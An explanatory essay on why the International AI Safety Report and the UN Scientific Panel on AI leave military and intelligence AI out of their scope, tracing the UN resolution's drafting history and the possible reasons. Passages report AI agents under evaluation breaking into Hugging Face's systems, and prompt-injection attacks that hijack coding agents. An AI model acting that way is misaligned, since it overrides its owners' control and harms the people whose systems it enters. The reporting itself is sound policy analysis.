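# Leaving Military and National-Security AI out of International Scientific Assessments

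## What are international AI assessments, and what is military AI?

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries evaluate the published research on a subject and tell governments what researchers know, where they disagree, and what nobody has yet studied. The experts do not run new experiments or recommend policy. Artificial intelligence (AI) has two main assessments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and has appeared in two full editions, both chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. Both deal mainly with civilian AI and leave out most military and intelligence uses.

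The idea of international AI assessments comes partly from climate policy. Experience there suggests that states are better placed to act together once they share a scientific account of the problem, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued while the first Safety Report was under way. AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm data. The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". An assessment is meant to ease it by telling governments how much researchers already know.

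The working rules for the first Safety Report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give a fair picture of what an international assessment involves. Writers synthesise the scientific literature on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, state where experts agree, and explain why experts disagree where they do. They may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. The process is open, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. That exception matters far more for weapons than for commercial chatbots, because experts who work from published research have little to synthesise when a state publishes nothing.

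### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and the second in February 2026 with more than 100. The 2025 edition covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them.

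Under the 2024 rules, the chair appoints the writers, decides the scope and makes the final decisions on the text. A team of about 30 people drafts the chapters. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel.

States and a few international organisations nominate the members of this last group, who comment on drafts but cannot veto them. If they cannot agree, the chair decides. Under the rules for the first report, a member who still objected could ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix. For the 2025 edition, the nominees came from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. China nominated a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated an official of its Department of Commerce. No member that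 year was listed as affiliated with a defence ministry, an armed force or an intelligence service. The list in the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States, and Russia is on neither list.

A secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, handles day-to-day administration together with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home. The report is international in its authorship and review, but it rests on an arrangement among governments, hosted by one of them, and has no treaty or UN mandate.

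### The UN Scientific Panel

Unlike the Safety Report, the UN Scientific Panel has a formal basis. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also limits it to the non-military domain. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a state. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not be members. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members.

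More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and on 3 March they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel's preliminary report (2026) lists members from several rival countries, with two each from the United States and China and one each from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran. Each member has promised to take no instructions from any government, so a Russian scientist on the Panel is weaker evidence of Moscow's commitment than an official nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel would be.

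The Panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Panel prepared its preliminary report of July 2026 in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Members broadly agree with the report, but none had to endorse every point. The Panel will present its next annual report at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

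The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue thematic briefs between annual reports on subjects it thinks pressing. It announced the first on 21 September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evidently, a body that answers to the whole General Assembly can respond to an event within months when its members want to.

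A UN secretariat supports the Panel but does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review its findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, member states meant to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help. They also could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel's work, and passed a resolution that left its rules of procedure open.

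The two bodies have many people in common. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the UN Scientific Panel, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the 2025 Expert Advisory Panel, now sits on the UN body. The Panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, so agreement between the two does not amount to two independent confirmations.

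### General-purpose and narrow AI

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples include large language models, which produce text and computer code, and the agents that developers build on them. These agents plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, often with little supervision. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as looking for tumours in breast scans or recognising vehicles in drone video.

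The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. Bengio said in 2025 that this was because general-purpose AI had advanced especially fast and researchers had studied its risks less. The UN Scientific Panel focuses on general-purpose systems but also discusses narrow ones, for example in medicine and farming.

Neither narrow nor general-purpose AI is inherently more dangerous, since a narrow system can steer a missile and a general-purpose one may only summarise meetings. Much of the AI in weapons and sensors is narrow, so an assessment restricted to general-purpose AI would leave it out even if nobody intended to exclude military AI. The boundary between the two categories is less firm than the definitions suggest, because developers often adapt general-purpose models to specialised jobs.

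### Four kinds of military and national-security AI

"Military AI" is a loose term. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the subject into the military uses of AI and the risks that civilian AI poses to international peace and security. That division is sound, but it has no obvious place for an intelligence agency or a state hacking unit, which may not belong to the armed forces. Sorting systems by who uses them and for what gives four kinds.

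Most people picture military AI as purpose-built weapons and targeting systems. These include autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. States have argued for more than a decade about which weapons count as autonomous. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore, among others, want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they fear a looser one would include ordinary guided missiles. Most other states, including Britain and Switzerland, hold that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Purpose-built military AI also includes decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets, plans or warnings but leave the decision to a human commander. A current example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to recognise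 objects in drone video. NATO bought the system in 2025.

Armed forces also use general-purpose models that companies first built for civilian customers. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop national-security uses of their models. A military may use such a model to draft supply plans or summarize field reports, tasks that differ little from its civilian uses. It may also use the model's output in a targeting system. An outsider who knows the public version of the model well would still not know which of these uses the military intended.

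Intelligence analysis and state cyber operations form a separate category. Agencies use AI to sift intercepted messages, satellite images and other material in volumes too large for human analysts, and state cyber units use it to find weaknesses in other countries' networks and break in. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups are using AI tools to assist in cyber operations. Their evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies. These companies can monitor the use of models they run on their own servers, but not the use of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) that a cyber unit has installed on a private machine, so the known cases are a minimum.

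The last kind is civilian misuse that harms security, in which private individuals or groups use a civilian system in ways that a state would treat as a threat to the public or the nation. The usual concern is biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. Those tests did not establish that the models would give such help, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the actual extent of the danger from non-state actors among the questions on which science cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Although this kind of misuse involves no army, defence and security ministries follow the subject closely.

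These kinds describe uses, and the same software can fall under several of them. The technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. The same language model could help a hospital write code, summarise intelligence for a general staff, search a foreign ministry's network for vulnerabilities, and answer questions from someone planning a poisoning. An assessment that leaves out "military AI" therefore has to exclude particular uses rather than whole models. Excluding all national-security uses would leave out more than excluding military uses alone, because the wider term also covers spy agencies and state cyber units.

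### Two claims about the exclusion

One argument for excluding military AI is that it keeps rival states taking part. Governments dislike foreign experts examining their weapons or intelligence work, and a state that expected an assessment to do so might refuse to nominate anyone or try to stop the assessment altogether. On this view, the United States, China and Russia can accept a common account of AI because it leaves out their armed forces. To support this argument, there must be reason to think that rivals would have stayed away or taken less part without the exclusion; the fact that they take part with one is not enough.

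The other claim, which counts against the exclusion, is that it leaves out the capabilities that rival states most need to understand about each other. A government can learn about a rival's commercial chatbots by opening an account. It is much harder to find out how well the rival's targeting software works, how much its commanders rely on it, or what its cyber units can now do unaided. A government that misjudges any of these could arm against a nonexistent threat or provoke a real one. This claim needs evidence that states do misjudge such things and that a shared scientific assessment could correct them.

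## What do the assessments leave out, and what do they still cover?

Both main assessments leave out purpose-built weapons and cover the misuse of civilian AI by criminals and terrorists. It is less clear whether they cover the cases in between, such as an army's use of a commercial language model or a spy agency's use of AI. That depends partly on the wording of each assessment's exclusion and partly on which subjects the writers chose to discuss.

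### The wording of the exclusions

The interim version of the Safety Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors and covered only general-purpose AI. It applied this limit to "this first publication", which left room for a wider scope later. It also excluded narrow AI for military purposes, such as autonomous weapons, on the grounds that other international forums already deal with it. Bengio kept the same boundary in the full edition of January 2025.

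That exclusion applies only to AI that is both narrow and military, such as software that steers a drone towards tanks. A commercial language model that a general staff uses to draft orders is military in its use but general-purpose in its design, so on a plain reading it stays within scope. Yet neither edition has a chapter on such uses. Both editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society at large, such as job losses or environmental damage). An armed force's lawful use of a working model does not fit easily under any of these headings. If the model gave a commander false information, that would count as a malfunction, and the editions' findings on unreliable models in civilian work would apply, though neither has a chapter that makes the connection.

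Bengio and colleagues limit the 2026 edition to general-purpose AI and, within it, to what they call "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A purpose-built targeting system is excluded because it is narrow, regardless of who owns it. The chapters on malicious use cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. This edition has no chapter on armed forces as users of AI either.

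The Safety Report's headings on weapons, however, have become more direct. The interim version had a chapter on "dual use science risks", which became "biological and chemical attacks" in 2025 and "biological and chemical weapons" in 2026. The report still discusses weapons mainly as something a malicious user might build with the help of a civilian model.

The UN Scientific Panel's exclusion is broader than the Safety Report's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that General Assembly resolution 79/325 limits its activities to "the non-military domain" and adds that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". This rule excludes both narrow and general-purpose military systems, including drones and language models used by a general staff. It is also harder to change, because the Panel is bound by a General Assembly decision, whereas Bengio,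 as chair, could widen the Safety Report's scope in its next edition. The same sentence of the resolution also applies to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Panel then extended the exclusion. The passage it quotes from the resolution does not mention biological or chemical weapons, but the Panel concluded that their malicious use in the military domain also lies outside its mandate. It kept malicious use by non-state actors within scope. This divides one technical subject according to who the user is. If a model can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, much of the evidence about the model would be the same whether the user is a terrorist or a state laboratory. A state usually has more skill, money and equipment, and the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme on record.

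A third assessment comes from the World Internet Conference, held every year in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, organises the conference. In November 2026 the conference released a report whose title translates as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. People's Daily's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026) recounts that Zeng Yi, who chairs the conference's AI committee, described the report as a survey of frontier risks and of how governments and companies manage them. Unlike the other two assessments, the report also proposes closer international coordination.

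Zeng co-leads the programme behind the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. At a drafting meeting that the World Internet Conference (2026) described in March, Zeng said the report would examine where countries agree and disagree about the risks of AI. The co-leads call military uses important but set them aside. That is a little surprising, because their previous report, written in 2025 with about 40 experts, warned that advancing AI threatens international security and "strategic stability". Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first, and threats to it are difficult to assess without looking at how armed forces use AI.

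Zeng was China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel for both the interim version and the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, and so had already reviewed two drafts with a military exclusion. The Chinese report therefore does not show that a separate group of scientists arrived at the same boundary independently.

### Coverage of the four kinds of military and national-security AI

The table below shows whether the two main assessments cover each of the four kinds of AI described earlier. "By name" means that the text explicitly excludes the subject. "By silence" means that the scope limits do not clearly exclude it, but no chapter covers it.

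| Kind of AI | Safety Report, 2024 and 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Scientific Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built weapons and targeting systems | Excluded by name | Excluded as narrow AI | Excluded by name |
| General-purpose models used by armed forces | Excluded by silence | Excluded by silence | Excluded by name |
| Intelligence analysis and state cyber operations | Partly covered (cyberattacks) | Partly covered (cyberattacks, including state-associated groups) | Partly covered (cyber capabilities and government surveillance) |
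| Civilian misuse that harms security | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The top and bottom rows are the most certain. On the second row, the UN Scientific Panel and the Safety Report leave out the same thing for different reasons. The difference could matter in future because Bengio's team could add a chapter on military uses of general-purpose models while keeping its focus on general-purpose AI, but the Panel would need a new decision from the General Assembly to cover them.

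The third row combines two activities that the assessments treat differently. All of them discuss the use of AI to attack computer systems, but none has a chapter on how intelligence agencies use AI to analyse the information they collect.

### What the 2026 Safety Report covers

Bengio and colleagues come closest to discussing state activity in their account of cyberattacks. They leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, but they say that criminals and state-associated groups already use it. "State-associated" is a cautious term that can describe a government's own hackers, a contractor, or a criminal gang that a government tolerates, and the evidence often does not allow a more specific description.

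The assessments' evidence on influence and manipulation is mainly about effectiveness. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs about as well as human-written text. According to the assessments, manipulation has been documented outside the laboratory but does not appear to be widespread. The experiments measure a message's effect on its reader, which does not depend on whether a foreign ministry or an advertising agency sent it. The results therefore also apply to state propaganda, although they do not show how much of it a particular state produces.

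For biological and chemical weapons, the main questions are whether AI models supply useful knowledge and whether practical obstacles would still stop a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues find that models can give expert-level laboratory instructions. They are less sure how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the physical work still holds people back, and they are least sure about novices. A state weapons programme would already have trained staff and laboratories, so tests on novices are weak evidence of how much AI would speed it up.

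### What the UN Scientific Panel found on security

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI excludes military AI, but its preliminary report includes several pages on security. The most detailed security findings are about software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a computer or take control of it. In April 2026, AI developers joined with large technology and financial institutions to search widely used software for these flaws before attackers could find them. Within weeks, new models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

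One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its exceptional security. The flaw allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine by sending two malformed packets. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. The Panel reports that a frontier model, starting from publicly disclosed flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, produced reliable exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Many organisations take weeks or months to install a repair after a flaw becomes public, and a model that writes exploits quickly makes that delay more dangerous.

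The Panel also gives two measures of the overall trend. The first is the number of security bugs fixed by developers of the Firefox browser, which rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, with the help of advanced models. That is at least 14 times the earlier rate, a larger increase than the 1,000% the Panel reports. The second is CyberGym, an academic test in which an AI agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best 2026 models succeeded on 83.1% of them, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier.

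These numbers measure what models can do for any user with access to them. The Panel notes that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and that developers restricted access to the strongest models for this reason. It describes the danger as tools falling into "the wrong hands", and does not discuss in this account whether a state cyber unit might already have comparable ones. It is harder to infer military strength from these results, because a successful operation also needs targets, access and people.

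Attackers can target AI systems themselves by corrupting a model's training data, or by hiding instructions in a web page or document so that an agent that reads it follows the attacker's orders instead of its owner's. In tests on widely used coding agents, such attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time. The Panel discusses this as a risk to critical infrastructure and civilian systems. An army that installed the same agents would have the same weakness, so the Panel covers part of the military problem without having to mention it.

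The Panel regards verification (checking whether an AI system works as intended) as an unsolved problem. It also warns of a "race to the bottom" in safety when corporations and countries simply compete with one another. The report therefore covers rivalry between states as a pressure that leads developers to neglect precautions, but it leaves out the military part of that rivalry.

### Private actors or states?

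The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Safety Report describe the people who misuse AI differently. The panel's summary reports that "criminals and bad actors" have used AI to help with cyberattacks. It warns that AI may allow "novice private actors" to commit fraud, break into computers, spread disinformation and misuse biotechnology. The panel's security chapter mentions help for "private actors" in spreading biological threats, and its list of evidence gaps refers to "non-State actors". The Safety Report, written five months earlier, also named state-associated groups.

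There is a good scientific reason to concentrate on private actors. States had capable hackers and weapons scientists long before language models existed, so the most novel effect of AI may be that it gives beginners some of the same abilities. This would explain the Panel's warning about the future, which is specifically about novices. It explains the sentence about past attacks less well, because state-associated groups were involved in some of them, and the Panel had access to that finding in the Safety Report, which it draws on.

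"Bad actors" could include governments, and the summary may have used the general term only for brevity. The wording may also reflect caution about the mandate, since a state's attack on another state's networks comes close to the military domain. But the resolution did not clearly require such caution, because civilian agencies carry out much state hacking. In the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, hackers entered American government networks through a compromised software update. Britain and the United States blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which is not part of the armed forces. The Panel could reasonably have treated this kind of espionage by a civilian agency as non-military.

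The Panel also criticises governments in general. Its chapter on human rights states that AI-powered surveillance allows "enhanced societal control by governments and businesses". The Panel cites a study across 37 countries which found that large language models rate countries more favourably where the state controls the media more tightly, possibly because state-controlled news ends up in the training data. It adds that states and powerful institutions now have a stronger incentive to use media control to shape the output of models.

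The Panel is more guarded about elections. It cites a study that identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. It describes robocalls that imitated a sitting head of state's voice and told people not to vote in a primary election. It also discusses the annulment of Romania's presidential election, after which the role of social media platforms remained in dispute. In the Romanian case, it considers the effect on voters and the platforms' conduct, but not whether a foreign government was involved. Readers can thus more easily find material in the report on governments' power over their own citizens than on their operations against other countries.

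This pattern suggests that the Panel's wording is narrower than the evidence available to it, and that a fuller account would have had to discuss states acting against each other. It is impossible to tell from the wording alone whether members meant to avoid the subject.

### Why intelligence uses are harder to place

The exclusions in the Safety Report's first two versions and in the UN resolution use the word "military" but do not mention intelligence. Some intelligence services belong to the armed forces, as the US National Security Agency does through the Department of Defense, and the UN exclusion presumably covers their work. Others, such as the CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, are civilian. If a military agency and a civilian one used the same model to translate intercepted messages, a strict reader of the resolution might conclude that only the civilian agency's use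 falls within the Panel's mandate.

In practice the assessments leave out both military and national-security AI. They come closest to intelligence work when they discuss privacy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and the 2025 edition each have a chapter on risks to privacy, and the Panel discusses surveillance of whole populations. These passages cover the people being watched and their rights, but not what an agency can learn about a rival state with AI, how often the agency's software makes mistakes, or whether analysts notice them.

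If the Panel writes down an exclusion, readers at least know that something is missing. Its report names subjects outside its mandate in one passage and subjects with evidence too weak for firm conclusions in another, so nobody should mistake the absence of autonomous weapons for a finding that they are unimportant. Intelligence analysis appears in neither. An official reading the report could not tell whether the Panel considered the subject outside its mandate, lacked published evidence, or spent its three months on other things.

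The Panel's next subjects will make the boundary harder to draw. It plans specialised briefs, possibly including ones on AI in space and on quantum technology, which interest armed forces and intelligence agencies as much as civilian researchers. Its preliminary report already describes systems that combine satellite imagery with weather data to warn of food shortages. AI that recognises failing crops in satellite images uses much the same methods as AI that recognises aircraft on a runway, but the resolution allows the Panel to assess only the first use.

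## Why is military AI left out?

The United Nations published successive drafts of the resolution that created its Scientific Panel, and they show when the military exclusion appeared and how it grew stricter. They do not identify the governments that wanted it, and neither the later drafts nor the final text gives a reason. The Safety Report has no similar record, because its chair decides the scope. Most explanations for the two exclusions are therefore inferred from how governments and scientists have behaved.

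### How the limit entered the UN mandate

The phrase "non-military domain" is older than the negotiations over the Panel. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI. The resolution, whose drafting the United States led, covered only AI systems in the non-military domain. Later that year the same phrase was used in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation in which UN members first decided to create a scientific panel on AI.

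The text reproduced in the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) shows that the Compact's statement of purpose still had no military limit at the end of May 2024. Kiki Fong Lim noticed, in an internet-governance mailing-list exchange that Karakhanyan (2024) joined, that the second revision mentioned the "non-military domain" four times, in passages on activities such as capacity-building (helping countries to acquire skills and equipment). The third revision removed the phrase from those passages and put it in the statement of purpose instead. This extended the limit from a few kinds of assistance to all the objectives, principles, commitments and actions in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024).

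Lim and Karakhanyan both asked whether the phrase covered national-security interests and defence intelligence or only active military operations. The resolution on the Panel, adopted a year later, does not define it either.

Negotiations on the Panel's mandate began in January 2025 under two co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who ran the meetings and wrote the drafts. After two rounds of talks with member states, they issued the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It proposed that the Panel assess the "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" of AI and give early warning of new developments, with no exception for military uses. The exclusion of military uses was added later, in three steps.

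| Version | Date in 2025 | What the military wording limits |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | Nothing |
| Revision 2 | 4 June | Only the Global Digital Compact |
| Revision 3 | 24 June | The resolution |
| Revision 4 | 17 July | The resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Adopted text | 26 August | The same as revision 4 |

In revision 2 of the UN General Assembly text, the words "non-military domain" describe only the Compact. A lawyer could have argued that the limit also applied to the Panel because the Compact had called for the Panel's creation, or that it did not because the sentence was about the Compact. By then, the Panel's task also no longer included "capabilities", only opportunities, risks and impacts.

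Revision 3 of the UN General Assembly draft limited the scope of the resolution, saying that it "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. This still left some room for the Panel to examine military AI, since a resolution can focus on one subject while the body it creates looks into another, and the Panel was free to issue thematic briefs as it saw fit. Revision 4, dated 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, which are "limited to the non-military domain".

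The clause is in the preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution, which gives the background to the numbered decisions. The paragraph that sets the Panel's task has no military exception. Diplomats usually treat a preamble as a guide to reading the decisions, not as a decision itself, so a bolder Panel might have argued for a little latitude. Its co-chair, Bengio, has shown no wish to do so. In June 2026 he told the Assembly that the Panel had not covered purely military applications and that it was "clearly in our mandate to avoid this", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript.

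### Which governments asked for it?

The available record does not show who asked for the limit. The calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists one consultation between revisions 2 and 3, on 11 June 2025, and none between revisions 3 and 4. The stricter July wording must therefore have come from written comments, private conversations, or a meeting missing from the calendar.

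The co-facilitators circulated revision 4 under a "silence procedure", in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), in *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, called the text final and gave states until 1 p.m. the next day. But *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August. At least one state had probably objected, though probably not to the military clause, which hardly changed between July and adoption. The most significant late change was to a different paragraph, where states dropped a plan to negotiate a declaration on AI governance and settled for consultations, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), an account by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

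People who followed the talks closely paid little attention to the clause. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported it as a clarification and named no delegation. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) listed changes as small as renaming a "side event" an "informal meeting", but did not mention that the military limit had been tightened.

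The adoption on 26 August 2025 gives no further clue to why military AI was left out. The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft, so there is no list of sponsoring states, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The Group of 77 (2025), the main bloc of developing countries, named its priorities as capacity-building, a meaningful role in nominating experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity. The European Union stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalled in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the contentious matter was independence from governments. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration,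 and richer countries firmly opposed it.

The June 2026 meeting made it clearer which states valued the limit. Russia asked that the Panel's work "pertain purely to the non-military area" and was the only state to mention the restriction by name. India called for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate, scope, and modalities" without singling out military AI. One of the nine subjects the European Union proposed for thematic briefs was the malicious use of AI by non-state actors, which suggests that it regarded the boundary as settled.

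Russia's defense of the limit in 2026 suggests, but does not prove, that it asked for the limit in 2025. The American-led resolution of 2024 had used the same phrase, and negotiators in New York often reuse wording that states have already accepted. Several governments may have wanted the clause, and there is no sign that any opposed it.

### Five possible reasons

Governments and scientists have stated few reasons for the exclusion. The table separates what they have put in writing from what observers infer.

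| Reason | Stated or inferred? | Assessment it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Other forums already deal with military AI | Stated in the interim Safety Report | Both |
| The evidence is secret | Inferred | Both |
| States would block the assessment or leave it | Inferred | Both, but especially the UN Panel |
| The sponsoring ministries lack authority over defence | Inferred, by analogy with two European legal texts | Mainly the Safety Report |
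| "General-purpose AI" already leaves out most weapons | The scope is stated; its effect on weapons follows from the definition | Safety Report only |

### Other forums already deal with military AI

The interim Safety Report gave this reason for leaving out autonomous weapons. The UN resolution does not mention it, but the UN had a separate process on military AI by the time the clause appeared. In December 2024 the Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), is dated 5 June 2025, one day after revision 2 and less than three weeks before revision 3. A delegation that wanted to keep the two subjects apart could have cited this report, though the timing may be a coincidence.

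Russia has made the argument most fully. Its 2025 submission for that report referred to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which meets in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the Assembly's disarmament committee that this group was the best forum for military AI. Russia would also accept talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, provided they covered aspects that no other forum discusses.

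This argument has some merit, since diplomats in Geneva have worked on autonomous weapons for more than a decade and conflicting accounts from two UN bodies would help nobody. But the Geneva group negotiates and does not assess evidence. Bruun and colleagues explain that its task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. Its talks concentrate on how the laws of war apply. China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the group's description of the weapons. The group's formal mandate does not extend well beyond lethal autonomous weapons, although Vorontsov maintains that its discussions do.

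The assessments also apply the rule about duplication inconsistently, since they cover other subjects that already have dedicated forums. Vorontsov praised a UN working group on information security that finished in 2025 and welcomed the permanent body that will succeed it, yet the Panel still wrote several pages about cyberattacks. Biological weapons have had a treaty since the 1970s, and the Safety Report has a chapter on them.

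Vorontsov also complained that "non-inclusive" forums, by which he apparently meant the international summits on responsible military AI, had begun to present states with expert reports. He called the reports' conclusions biased and said the practice was unacceptable because it replaced the work of UN members. Russia's position would therefore keep a scientific assessment of military AI out of the UN Panel on the grounds that other bodies cover the subject, yet make one unwelcome from those bodies on the grounds that governments should do the work themselves. This division of labour makes sense only if somebody does the scientific part, and the Geneva group was not set up to do it.

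### The evidence is secret

No document gives secrecy as a reason for the exclusion, but observers infer it from how the assessments work. Both rely on existing research, so a scientist with a security clearance could not cite classified test results, and other members could not check claims based on them.

The assessments lack some evidence even on civilian AI. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel's report would not contain all the evidence governments wanted, "simply because it doesn't exist yet". Evidence on military systems may exist, but governments often forbid its publication.

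Secrecy would justify a short chapter with wide uncertainty, but it does not require leaving military AI out. The Panel already names subjects on which the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions, and it could have included targeting software among them. AI companies also keep a great deal secret, including most details of how they train their models. The assessments handle this by using outside tests and company disclosures, and by stating plainly what nobody outside the companies knows.

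Some evidence about military AI is also public, including government submissions, purchasing contracts, audits, and experiments on how far people trust a machine's advice. The chapter by Bruun and colleagues synthesizes open sources and also illustrates their limits. An outsider can find out which states want the word "lethal" in a definition, but not how often a particular army's software mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks.

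Uneven secrecy may be a greater obstacle than secrecy itself. Some governments publish defence budgets, audit reports and test failures, while others publish almost nothing. A careful summary of the open literature would therefore contain far more about the United States and its allies, including their mistakes, than about Russia or China. The United States could complain that it was being punished for openness, and Russia or China could complain that the descriptions of their forces came from Western sources. An assessment could include a warning about this imbalance but could not remove it.

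### States would block the assessment or leave it

No government has said publicly that it would leave if the Panel took up military AI, though many people assume that the risk of governments leaving is the real reason for the omission. India came closest to such a warning in June 2026, when it described the Panel's terms of reference as "a carefully negotiated balance" and argued that confidence in the process and "broad ownership" of the work depended on preserving it. This implied that states might feel less committed to the Panel if the terms they had agreed to changed.

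There is better evidence that military technology divided states during the talks on the Compact. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that more than ten states broke a silence procedure on the Compact, and that governments clashed over the military use of technology and cross-border data flows. The German foundation does not name the states on either side of the military dispute.

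No state has a veto in the General Assembly, however. Before the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact as an annex, Russia and five other states proposed a late amendment against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. A large enough majority could have overridden a few objectors on the Panel's mandate in the same way.

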